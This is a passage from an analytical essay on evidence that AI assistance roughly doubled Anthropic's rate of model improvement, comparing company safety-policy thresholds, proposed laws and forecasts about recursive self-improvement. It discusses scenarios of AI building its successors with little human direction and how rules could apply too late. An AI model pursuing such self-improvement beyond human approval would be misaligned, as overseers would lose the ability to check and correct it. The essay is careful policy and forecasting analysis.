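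The jump may also have been temporary. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. If Anthropic trained it with more compute than the usual trend would predict, later models might return to a slower pace.

METR could test this because it had scores for newer models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. With these models added, the estimate rose from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump, the estimate should have fallen. Mowshowitz argues that the single-jump explanation was defensible based on public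 models alone, but no longer is.

For Anthropic, the new data counter most of Naam's argument. A lasting change of slope is now the more likely reading, though it depends on a few models from a few months. Forecasting AI Futures raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on its own index. It also mentions that Naam had tried to convert the Mythos Preview score to make it comparable with public ones. The new data don't resolve this concern, because METR's main estimate uses the same internal index, and more points on that index can't show whether it is biased. The data also don't show that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

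### What caused it

METR had Anthropic's records of training compute and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation, did not cause the speedup. Anthropic was already using more compute each year before October 2025, so compute can explain a faster rate only if its own growth sped up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. If that held for Anthropic's index too, going from 14 to 27 points a year would take almost three extra doublings a year, which means training compute would have had to grow by an additional factor of about seven each year. A change of that size would be hard to miss in the company's records.

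Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause of the speed-up. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind it.

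The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the new pace is really 1.3, the same share makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If it is 3, the figure is about 2.1.

In the interviews, a researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Now that AI writes the code, they try far more of them. This fits the growth in code at Anthropic. It also explains why progress rises less than the number of experiments, since people presumably skipped the least promising ideas first.

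Dean Ball accepts that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but questions what explains the speedup. In Hyperdimensional, he notes that laboratories need compute for more than training, because they also run models that write code, design experiments, produce synthetic data and analyse results. Every frontier laboratory has expanded this inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. Ball adds that other sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, objected to the lack of rigour that the redactions caused, or argued that spending on compute was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

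Ball's point is compatible with METR's attribution, because an agent that runs on a newly bought chip is still AI doing research. But it matters for what happens next. Suppose Anthropic doubles its research output by running ten times as many copies of the same model. AI produced the gain, but the model didn't improve, and the next gain will depend on buying more chips. If output had doubled because the models got better on the same number of chips, those models would have helped improve the next ones. The real gain probably comes from both more chips and better models, and METR's 80% doesn't separate them.

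### What a doubling demands of the researchers

The 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. It was an average for the company's most capable internal model, and double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR gave the polls little weight, partly because people had put so little effort into answering.

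Even so, if AI doubled the overall pace, the researchers' own work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. Researchers speed up only the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast to double the total (0.5 from compute plus 1.5 from algorithms). If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
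2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, making labour 4 times as productive only doubles the pace of discovery. So the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in discovery, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the increase needed today at perhaps 10 times.

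She compares this to speeding up everything Anthropic's researchers do tenfold, including thinking and talking, so that they live through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic probably couldn't have got the same effect by hiring more people, however many, because a team of ten doesn't produce ten times as much as one person.

Cotra notes that her figure fits the staff's figure of 12 times surprisingly well, but the calculation is so sensitive that it would fit many answers. The table repeats her first two steps, assuming that compute and algorithms contribute equally and that AI is responsible for the whole acceleration.

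| Overall pace | Improvement in algorithms needed | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Every row is within the range that METR considers unsurprising. A poll result of 3 times or 20 times would also have matched one of the rows, so the agreement adds little evidence for either number.

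The size of the productivity increase that a doubling implies can also be a reason to doubt the doubling. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, read literally, this means the company would do just as well without AI if its technical employees could do four hours' work in every hour, and called that very unlikely. Anyone who still finds a fourfold increase hard to believe has reason either to doubt that AI has doubled the overall pace or to reject one of Cotra's assumptions.

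A tenfold increase in labour would not by itself mean that acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires research productivity to rise roughly tenfold over 16 points of Epoch's index. In Cotra's model, ten times the labour raises the pace of discovery only about threefold, because experiments still need chips. If that gain came over the same 16 points, it would be about half the required rise on a logarithmic scale.

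### Assistants rather than researchers

METR's interviews suggest that people still do the research, with help from AI. Staff said the acceleration came primarily from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous contributions. There were signs, though, that autonomous work would soon play a larger role, particularly in some parts of model training. Anthropic's own index fits this, since a person supervised every task that Claude led.

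If METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, Anthropic is a real case of progress speeding up substantially before full automation.

Ball, by contrast, counts the acceleration as weak recursion, in which a technology is an input to its own production. METR found faster improvement on "well-specified tasks", and Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks, following objectives that managers and executives have set for the whole company.

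Ball is probably right about the people, but METR's phrase about well-specified tasks gives him little support. The tasks in METR's finding are tests of a model's capability, not the jobs Claude does for Anthropic's researchers. A laboratory could produce a model that does better on such tests whether it was fully automatic or used no AI assistance. The interviews are much better evidence for Ball's conclusion, because the staff described how the work gets done.

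### Will the rate keep rising?

METR has good though incomplete evidence that Anthropic's rate of improvement has increased, and weaker evidence that AI caused most of the increase. It has not shown that better models keep speeding up the research and so keep raising the rate. The finding is compatible with a one-off speed-up, a feedback loop that weakens with each round, or one that sustains itself.

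The method can't easily distinguish a single jump in pace from a continuing acceleration. A line with one bend has a constant slope on each side of the bend, so it can show that the pace changed but not whether it is still changing. If Anthropic's pace jumped to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025 and stayed there, the following year brought 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace. A steady climb from 1 to 2.8 times the old pace over that year would have brought the same total. But in the next twelve months, the constant pace would bring another 1.9 years' worth, while a pace that kept climbing at the same rate would bring 3.7.

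Epoch AI has looked for acceleration in AI capabilities generally by comparing several trend shapes, including a straight line, a line with a bend, and curves that keep getting steeper. Distinguishing a bend from a curve requires accurate scores for many models released after the change. Anthropic has only a year's worth of such scores, and uncertainty about the scale itself could make a straight line look curved.

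Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to prevent it, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Cotra likewise writes that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz's forecast also requires AI to do the research without people directing it, since that is what full recursion usually means. According to the staff METR interviewed, people still direct the research.

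The best argument for expecting more acceleration is that METR found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current one. Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. Even if nothing prevents further progress, returns could still diminish, and progress could continue at twice the old pace for years without speeding up again.

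Information about other companies doesn't yet settle the question. The assessment covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI's statement that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028 describes a goal but doesn't measure its pace. Revenue is easier to compare. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's had.

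More time would help to distinguish the possibilities. If Anthropic's models are much better in October 2027 but the company still improves them at about twice the old rate, with staff and chips growing as they did before, the feedback is weak or damped. If the rate has doubled again under the same conditions, compounding is the most likely explanation. Anthropic's promised report could help sooner by giving the pace of improvement for each half-year, along with the growth in staff and in the chips that run its agents.

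## Definitions in company safety policies and proposed laws

Anyone writing a rule about recursive self-improvement must choose what to measure, and the main options are how fast models improve, how much of the staff's work AI could take over, and how much human direction remains. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before while people still directed the research. A limit on the rate of improvement could therefore apply to the company today, but a ban on fully autonomous research would not.

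Most of the detailed definitions are in AI companies' own safety policies, which list the capabilities that would make a company's models dangerous and the protections it plans to have in place by the time those capabilities appear. OpenAI's 2023 policy, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, warned of an AI that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". Any laboratory with a feedback gain above zero fits that description, so the description can't serve as a threshold without a number.

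### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now, the company evaluates this ability only in AI research. In the version that took effect in July 2026, passing either of two tests is enough to meet the threshold.

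Models pass the replacement test if they could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The acceleration test has three parts and is for what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration" and the company's share-offering document calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
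2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

The third part is a mild version of compounding, because Anthropic has to show only that further acceleration looks likely, not that g is above 1.

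The policy explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a laboratory triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. The rate of progress has doubled if one year brings an 81-fold gain, two normal years' worth (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. If the algorithms improved only twice as fast as usual, they would become nine times as efficient and the total gain would be 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

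The baseline is harder to determine. Anthropic's rate of progress has to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. METR instead used the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, which may be a lower bar. That trend was 14 points a year, so a rise to 27 would nearly double it. But if the fastest earlier rate over three generations had been 17 points a year, the policy would require 34.

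Passing the test doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers, systematic checks of Claude's alignment, better internal testing of safeguards, and public reports that an outside expert reviews. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as safeguards that would hold even against a malicious employee with the highest level of access, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

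### One company under three policies

METR roughly estimates that Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as they used to and that AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, while people still direct the research. Suppose everyone accepts these estimates as exact.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached High if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reached Critical if it could fully automate AI research, as shown either by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

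The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels for machine-learning research. The first applied once using AI had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The second applied to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise these documents, so the results below hold only for the 2025 versions.

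| Threshold | What it measures | Has the imaginary company crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, acceleration | Speed and its cause | Probably, depending on the baseline |
| Anthropic, replacement | Human roles AI could fill | No, if people direct the work because AI can't |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Help to each researcher | Very likely |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Autonomy, or a fivefold speed-up | No, on the same condition |
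| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | Speed and its cause | Yes, if a doubling is "substantial" |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | Human roles AI could fill | No, on the same condition |

The condition in the table is needed because the replacement and automation thresholds depend on what AI could do if the people left. A company might keep its researchers in charge of work that its models could do alone. METR's interviews suggest that Anthropic is not yet in this position.

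The imaginary company very likely reaches OpenAI's High level, because doubling the overall pace requires researchers to become several times as productive, and giving each of them an assistant would probably raise their productivity by less than that. It is far from the speed in the Critical level, because a new generation takes half as long as before rather than a fifth as long.

The wording of Anthropic's acceleration test permits two readings, and the company meets the test on only one of them. On the looser reading, Anthropic must double its old pace, which it has done. On the stricter reading, it must double the pace it could manage today without AI. That pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so the threshold is 2.4 times the old pace. METR's figures for Anthropic fall between the two thresholds. The looser reading fits the policy better, because Anthropic would have little reason to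 ask whether extra staff or chips caused the doubling if the baseline already allowed for them.

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models in risk reports, and METR has reviewed the conclusions about automated research in two of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed, but mostly for reasons that weren't in the report, such as its own tests of the model. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR criticised the design of Anthropic's staff survey and objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

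METR came closer to disagreeing with the August report about the threshold itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. That is within 2% of a doubling, and the uncertainty is far larger than 2%. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

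Anthropic also had to consider what caused the speed-up of 2025. In the August report, it was fairly confident that something other than AI had produced the speed-up, though it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. A company can therefore be close to the required speed and still doubt that it meets the second part of the test.

Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. Zinner compared successive versions of the documents Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

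| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| September | System card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress at least 1.5 times as fast |
| 26 October | First share-offering document | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
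| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

The September figure comes from thezvi, which also reproduces Ajeya Cotra's response to METR's assessment. She wrote on 5 November that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic reached the same result five days later, but it based its determination on what it expected to happen, while Cotra was judging progress that METR had measured.

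The last two rows of the table can both be true, because the system card is about one model and the amendment is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic hadn't loosened the definition in the meantime. When Zinner checked on 12 November, the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was still the August risk report.

The policy allowed this change of position because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. An expectation can trigger precautions before the benchmark scores arrive, which is useful because, as the company told investors, much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". But outsiders can't check the expectation. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. The material that Anthropic kept METR from publishing also included forecasts for future models.

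The determination is good evidence that Anthropic expects a doubling, since companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such documents. It is weaker evidence that a doubling has happened, and no evidence that Claude can build its successor alone. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, whose headline refers to AI "capable of improving itself", makes this last point about the filing.

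### Laws, treaties and a waiting period

Governments have raised concerns about AI that builds AI. Transformer cites the European Union's AI Act and a White House national security memorandum. Restricting such AI by law is harder. After reading METR's assessment, Ben Lorica asked what regulators should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and control over the general pace of frontier AI. The speed limit would bar a company from using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones for 60 to 90 days after finishing it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’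 on AI*, Anthropic is adopting its own 14-day wait and may lengthen it.

Amodei's rule is easier to apply than a threshold because the company only needs to know when the model was ready and what its staff used it for. Nobody has to work out whether progress has doubled, what caused it, or whether humans still direct the research.

A wait lengthens each cycle of the loop but doesn't change how strongly one improvement leads to another. In Burtsev's model, an extra improvement with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. If the wait adds its full length to each cycle, 14 days lowers that limit to about 2.1-fold and 90 days to about 1.7-fold. If AI had shortened the cycle to one month, the limit would be about 130-fold a year without a wait, about 28-fold with a 14-day wait and about 3.4-fold with a 90-day wait. So the rule would slow a company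 fairly little at today's speeds but would slow a runaway loop a great deal. It would have less effect if the company spent the wait on safety tests it would have run anyway, or if the previous model was nearly as useful.

The phrase "improve the capabilities" is hard to apply. A tool for reading a model's internal workings could serve safety research and also reveal a better training method. A company could also describe much of its engineering as security or maintenance. The rule would need its own definition of capability research and inspectors who could see how staff used the model.

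A model can help build its successor long before customers see it, so a law that applied only on release would not cover most of the self-improvement loop. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei's framework would require companies to assess the risks before they trained a frontier model or deployed it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

Anthropic had earlier shared a different draft bill with Congress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the leaked text as a variation on the Frontier Act, another bill, and as stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company from developing or deploying a system. If he is right, even a perfect definition of self-improvement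 would have had little effect in that bill. Calvin also complained that the compliance framework Anthropic keeps alongside its main policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

A proposed international red line relies on human approval instead. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao declared that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rules out the fully automatic laboratory but permits very fast progress as long as people approve and help. The limit also depends on what counts as approval, since a manager who signs off on every training run without understanding the plans has still given explicit approval.

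### Ball's worry about broad rules

Dean Ball fears that alarm about recursive self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. In Hyperdimensional, he compares this to the climate movement, parts of which he says moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing economic growth and energy use in general.

His worry is justified for the loosest definitions. A law that forbade companies to use AI in developing a more capable AI would cover an assistant that fixes a bug in a training script, a language model that filters spam from training text, and AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini. Every frontier laboratory would have been breaking the law for years, so a regulator could not tell from a violation whether a company had become more dangerous.

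A broad ban would also stop some safety work. Ball notes that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on capable AI for tasks such as monitoring other agents, strengthening cybersecurity and studying how models work. Exempting safety research would help, but it would have the same problem as the waiting period, since some of that research also makes models more capable.

Neither Anthropic's acceleration test nor Amodei's waiting period has this flaw. A company could have AI write all its code without meeting the acceleration test, as long as its models didn't improve much faster. The waiting period would restrict each new model for a limited time, and engineers could keep using the previous one. So Ball's objection, though strong against a ban on AI-assisted research, is much weaker against these two rules.

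### Rules that apply too late

A law could make the opposite mistake by applying only when AI does all the research. Suppose a laboratory improves its models five times as fast as before, with AI doing 99% of the research and three people choosing between plans written by AI. The law would apply only once those three people left, even if the models then improved no faster.

Companies would also have little reason to cross such a line before Cotra's supremacy milestone, when their human researchers start to hinder the work. Even then, a company could avoid crossing it by keeping a few people with nominal authority.

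Ball also wants humans to keep control "not just in name but in actual fact". That standard is better than counting people, but a regulator would find it much harder to check whether it had been met.

People who want an earlier trigger argue that the dangerous period begins while people still direct the research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* warns that as development speeds up, there is less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one. Whether or not people direct the research, a two-month safety test takes up a third of a six-month cycle but two-thirds of a three-month one.

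Measurement is also slow. Suppose a laboratory's pace of progress rises steadily from 1 to 2 over a year and keeps rising at the same rate. If evaluators then need six months of new models to confirm the doubling, the pace will have reached 2.5 by the time they finish. Some of the protections that Anthropic links to its threshold, such as security against the best-equipped attackers, may take more than six months to build.

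An early trigger will sometimes be a false alarm, so how early to set it depends on what it requires. If it requires better logs and an outside review, a false alarm wastes some of the company's money and staff time. If it halts development, the loss is far greater, so the evidence should be stronger. Anthropic's policy mentions that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could bring in milder versions of the same protections.

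Ball is closer to the supporters of an early trigger than his criticism suggests. He thinks that weak recursion alone justifies requiring the largest companies to accept embedded evaluators, report worrying incidents, maintain strong cybersecurity and undergo audits.

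## How loose usage distorts forecasts

A lawmaker can write one definition of recursive self-improvement into a law, but forecasters have to combine evidence and arguments from people who use the term in different senses. Even with sound evidence, they can go wrong in four ways.

### Borrowed consequences

One mistake is to predict, from evidence of AI-assisted progress, consequences that people have argued for only in the case of an autonomous, compounding loop. Suppose someone argues, "Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so AI is improving AI. That is recursive self-improvement, which leads to an intelligence explosion, so an explosion is under way." The evidence shows recursive self-improvement only in the loosest sense of the term, but the conclusion relies on Good's argument, which was about machines that design better machines than people can. One way to test such an argument is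 to replace Claude with something else that fits the loose sense, such as compilers, which have helped to build better compilers for decades without anyone concluding that an explosion is under way.

80,000 Hours cites METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. It then describes a chain in which each model does more of the work, so each successor arrives sooner than the last. It calls this recursive self-improvement and says that Anthropic "might be on the cusp of it". METR measured a faster pace, but it did not find that each model speeds up the next by a growing amount. 80,000 Hours hedges fairly with "might", but a reader could easily think that METR had measured the whole chain.

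Loose usage can also lead people to apply a figure about recursive self-improvement to ordinary AI-assisted progress. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark warns that small failures multiply when AI systems build their successors. He calculates that an alignment method with 99.9% accuracy would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 60% accurate after 500. He is writing about recursive self-improvement, where generations might follow one another quickly. Anyone who quoted the 60% figure as a danger of today's coding assistants would be assuming the speed of a loop that nobody has built. With a new generation every six months, 500 generations would take 250 years, and people could correct mistakes along the way.

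A new kind of model can speed up AI progress whether or not AI did any of the research behind it. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of returns to research, separates the question of whether AI will soon automate AI research from the question of whether progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He breaks the feedback loop into three links and considers what METR's result implies for each.

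- Better models provide more research labour. A moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in labour, so he now thinks this link is much stronger than he did.
- More labour produces more research overall, unless a shortage of chips gets in the way. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running into that limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views. He had always found it more plausible that the limit would appear later, so he changes his mind only a little.
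- More research produces better models. Some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, so this link also looks somewhat stronger.

Davidson concludes that full automation is considerably closer than he had thought, but that an explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely. Summarizing both conclusions as "recursive self-improvement is nearer" would lose this difference. His evidence about chips would be weaker if Anthropic had many more chips for experiments in 2026 than in 2025, because the extra labour would then have had extra chips to work with.

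### Counting AI's help twice

Suppose an index of AI capability rose 15 points a year before AI helped with the research, and rises 30 points a year now that it does. The current rate already includes the doubling from AI's help, so if that help stays the same, next year's gain will be 15 × 2, or 30 points. A forecaster who doubles the current rate to account for AI's help counts that help twice and predicts a gain of 60.

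The forecaster may have good reasons to expect more help from AI next year. If AI triples the original pace instead of doubling it, the gain will be 15 × 3, or 45 points. Multiplying the current 30 by three would give 90, which is wrong because the multiplier applies to the pace it was measured against, the original 15.

The mistake is harder to see when the trend covers a long period. Suppose the index rose 15 points a year for two years without AI's help and 30 points in a third year with it. The average is 20 points a year. A forecaster who doubles this average "to allow for AI" gets 40, which is a third too high, because the average already includes some of AI's help.

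People can also count the same news twice when they revise a forecast. In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI was more useful for research than he had expected, so he expected faster progress that year. He added in a footnote, "We shouldn't double count this", because his forecast already assumed that progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research.

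If a forecast of 2031 assumes that the pace of progress will double in 2026, and it does, the date should stay the same. Only a speed-up that comes earlier or is larger than the forecast assumed is a reason to choose an earlier date.

### A faster pace and a rising pace

The claim that AI has doubled the pace of research does not imply that the pace will keep rising. If AI's help stays constant after that, research continues at the doubled pace. A forecaster who hears the claim and expects the pace to double again every year has added an assumption about growth.

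The table shows how much this assumption matters. It measures progress by how many years it would have taken at the old pace, and the calculation changes the pace once a year.

| | AI keeps the pace at 2 times the old one | AI's multiplier doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 2 |
| Second year | 2 | 4 |
| Third year | 2 | 8 |
| Total after three years | 6 | 14 |

An index that used to rise 15 points a year would gain 45 points in three years without AI's help. It would gain 90 if AI doubled the pace and the multiplier stayed at two, and 210 if the multiplier started at two and kept growing. The last two cases are identical in the first year, and no one has observed Anthropic's faster pace for much longer than that.

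Extrapolating from two measurements is also risky. In spring 2026, Todd noted that Anthropic's researchers had reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6 in February and four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards, a rise he put at about 16-fold a year. At that rate, they would have been 64 times as productive by the following spring. Todd did not predict this, and he doubted the size of the reported gains.

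The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of a very fast takeoff. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

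The group models the growth of AI's contribution separately, so it hasn't simply mistaken a level for a growing rate. But METR's figure supplies only the starting point, so a reader who doubts that the multiplier will keep rising can accept the 1.7 and still reject the date.

Forecasts can agree because they share a source. In thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Todd says this agrees with other methods. That agreement is weaker evidence if those methods also rely on Anthropic's data, as the AI Futures Project's November update does through METR.

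### Five events with similar names

People often compare forecasts of automated AI research as if everyone were predicting the same event. The table gives the best-known examples.

| Forecast | Event | Human role | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, spring 2026 | An AI system could plausibly build its own successor autonomously | None | At least 60% by the end of 2028, but not expected in 2026 |
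| Greenblatt's AI research parity, spring 2026 | A leading company would do better without anyone who works on AI research than with only the AI of 2020 | People may still add value | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| AI Futures Project's automated coder, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Human researchers may still be essential | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
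| AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | People may remain | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | A model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" | Not specified | A goal for March 2028, with no probability |

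The automated coder comes from Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and OpenAI's wording comes from The Indian Express.

Clark's 60% and Greenblatt's 30% share a deadline, but the two men could give these different numbers without disagreeing about what will happen. Clark doesn't specify how good the successor has to be, or how much slower the research may go without people. An AI that could build a slightly better successor at great expense might therefore qualify long before a company would prefer it to human staff.

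Clark and Greenblatt probably also disagree. Clark argues that most AI research is methodical engineering, so AI might automate its own development without radical new ideas. He relies on public tests, some of which show rapid progress. The best score on a test of reproducing the results of published papers rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another test, AI agents took small language models through the later stages of training. By April 2026 the resulting models scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human experts. Greenblatt gives more weight to judgement, which he thinks improves more slowly than other skills. Even so, his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 had almost doubled from about 15%.

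Even "full automation" has more than one meaning. Redwood Research gives it a 26% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and defines it as the point at which dismissing all human staff would slow progress by only about 5%. Cotra's earlier definition allowed a slowdown of up to 25%, so a company could meet her definition but not Redwood's. The two define parity the same way, so the gap of about a year between their median forecasts for it, early 2030 for Cotra and early 2031 for Redwood, is a real disagreement.

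The automated coder should normally come before parity, because a company could replace its engineers and still need people to choose experiments. One reader of Greenblatt's post asked whether parity should come first, and the names "coder" and "parity" don't make clear which is harder.

Subtracting one median forecast date from another can give a misleading estimate of the time between the two events. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats top human experts at almost everything is about 3.5 years after his median for AI research parity. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the gap to be about 1.75 years. The two figures differ because either step could take a very long time.

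For example, suppose each of two independent steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for the first step is one year. The chance that both take one year is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the median for finishing both is eleven years. Subtracting the first median from the median for both suggests that the second step takes ten years, although it will most likely take one.

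### What a strict definition can miss

Using only the strictest sense of the term leads to the opposite error. Suppose that in October 2025 a sceptic predicted that no AI would build its successor without people in the next year, and concluded that progress would continue at its usual pace. The prediction was right, since people still directed Anthropic's research in October 2026. But if METR's estimate is right, the conclusion was badly wrong, because the company made about two years' worth of progress in that year. If an index had been rising 15 points a year, the sceptic would have forecast another 15 points, and it would have risen about 30.

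METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, that it overlooked acceleration before full automation, shows that an AI company can make the same mistake.

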